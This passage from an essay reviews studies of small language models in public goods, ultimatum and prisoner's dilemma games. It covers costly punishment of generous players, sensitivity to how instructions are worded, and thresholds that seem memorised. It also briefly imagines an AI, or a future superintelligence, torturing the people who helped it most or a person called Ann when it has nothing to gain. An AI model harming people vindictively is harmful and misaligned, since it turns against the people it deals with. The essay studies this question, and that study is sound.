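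The first round provides better evidence because no one has been punished yet, so no one can be retaliating. The models with 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters punished generous players heavily in that round, but the 7-billion-parameter model first punished selfish players and began punishing generous ones only later. Teo considers these results unstable because they change with the model's size and the wording of the instructions. The program that read the models' answers also counted any answer it could not parse as a decision not to punish.

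An AI that punished this way might pick whoever stood out. It might therefore torture the people who had helped it most, even if it did not resent them as AM does.

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) obtained public goods game results from eleven models in August. Seven were from the Qwen family, and the others were Google's Gemma 2, Microsoft's Phi-3, Meta's Llama 3.1 and a model from the French company Mistral. All were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. At least one player spent points on punishment in a median of 97% of games. Each game gave four players ten chances to punish, which makes a high percentage less surprising, but the amounts were also large, with a median of 2.5 points spent per player per round. At that rate, each player would spend 2.5 points and lose 7.5 to other players' punishment,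 together half of the 20 points it received.

The punishment did not make the groups more cooperative. Bin Tareaf could compare games with and without punishment for nine of the models, and four of them contributed less by the end when punishment was allowed. The largest drop was 53% of what a player could contribute. The models that spent the most on punishment generally had the largest drops. Two of the Qwen models never punished anyone, and their contributions stayed the same. Models from the same company differed so much that it is unsafe to say language models in general are vengeful.

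These models may also fail to adjust when punishment stops being useful. Teo told models that they were playing the final round, when contributing could no longer protect later cooperation. The largest still contributed its usual amount in all but one of the versions tested. Selten's chain store, by contrast, would not start a price war in the last town. A model that acts the same way at the end of a game as in the middle might keep punishing only because that is how it usually plays that kind of game. More advanced models seem less likely to make this mistake, since Teo cites other research in which they did stop cooperating in the last round.

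### Following the story instead of the payoffs

Language models were trained on text about many of these experiments, so their answers may repeat the published results. Bin Tareaf tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing. Rejecting a low offer punishes the proposer, but the responder gains nothing by it if the two play only once. People often reject offers below about a third of the total.

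In a second version, the responder got 40 points for rejecting. A responder who cared only about points should have rejected every offer below 40 and accepted every offer above it. Of the twelve models tested, only R1-Distill, a small model trained on reasoning, switched from rejecting to accepting at that point. It rejected offers of up to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 and above.

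Alibaba's Qwen3-32B rejected offers of up to 30 points but accepted 33 and 37, although rejecting those too would have earned it more. Bin Tareaf takes this as a sign that it had memorised the point at which people usually reject. Another Qwen model accepted every offer, including offers of 10 points when rejecting them would have given it 40. In the ordinary version, Gemma 2 and the oldest Qwen model rejected nearly every offer. These rejections were hardly punishment for low offers, since the offers went up to an even split of 50 points each.

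Small changes to the instructions could also alter how the models behaved. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Bin Tareaf changed only the order in which the instructions listed the two actions, and one model's rate of cooperation fell by 58 percentage points. Such a change would not make a person forget a real grudge.

So the punishment in these games is poor evidence that present models want anyone to suffer, because some of it seems to come from copying people and some from misunderstanding the rules. A superintelligence would be much less likely to misunderstand its situation with Ann, so if it tortured her when it had nothing to gain, the more likely explanation would be that it wanted to.
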